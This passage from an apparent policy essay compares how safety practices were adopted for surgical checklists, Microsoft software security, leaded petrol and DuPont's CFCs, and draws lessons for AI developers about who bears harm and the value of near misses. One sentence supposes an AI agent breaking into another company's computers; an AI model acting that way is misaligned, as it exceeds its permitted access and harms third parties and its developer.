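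| Surgical checklist | The eight-hospital study | Fewer complications, but little direct gain for the team | Government orders, in Ontario | Less than 5 years to formal adoption | Routine practice in some hospitals, paperwork in others |
| Microsoft | Its own security engineers | Keeping large customers | Worms and complaints from buyers | Months after the 2001 worms | Brief costly restraint, then routine practice that later slipped |
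| Leaded petrol | Industry scientists, then independent ones | None for makers of the additive | EPA, courts and catalytic converters | 48 years from Henderson's warning to the first health rule | Restraint that government imposed |

The delays are only rough guides because they depend on which event you count from. DuPont acted 14 years after the first paper but less than two weeks after the Ozone Trends Panel's report. Like the famous cases from biology, these five cases can't show how often trusted evidence changes what people do.

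These cases show that a company's willingness to adopt safety practices depends heavily on who pays for the harm. Worms hurt the businesses that bought Microsoft's software, and those businesses could complain or leave. Harvard's hospitals paid when an anaesthetist made a mistake. But the makers of lead additives and ozone-depleting chemicals harmed people who were not their customers, such as children who breathed in lead and people who got skin cancer because the ozone layer had thinned. Governments had to act before those companies would give up their products. A catastrophe from AI would also fall mostly on people who had no contract with the developer, although some of the smaller failures that come first, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers, would cost the developer money if courts made it pay.

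DuPont was one of the manufacturers of the lead additive in the 1920s, and it gave up CFCs more than 60 years later. The law, the company's managers and much else had changed by then, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. But DuPont had other chemicals to sell in place of CFCs, whereas a company that made only the lead additive had no replacement. A frontier developer that had to give up its most capable models would be more like that company, unless customers would pay more for a weaker model with better evidence of safety.

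In all five cases, people could eventually measure the harm or count the accidents. Anaesthetists learned from near misses long before they had enough deaths to study, and AI developers could do the same with incidents like the Hugging Face attack. But near misses are useful only if they resemble the disaster people want to prevent, and nobody yet knows how closely the failures of today's AI agents resemble those of much more capable ones.
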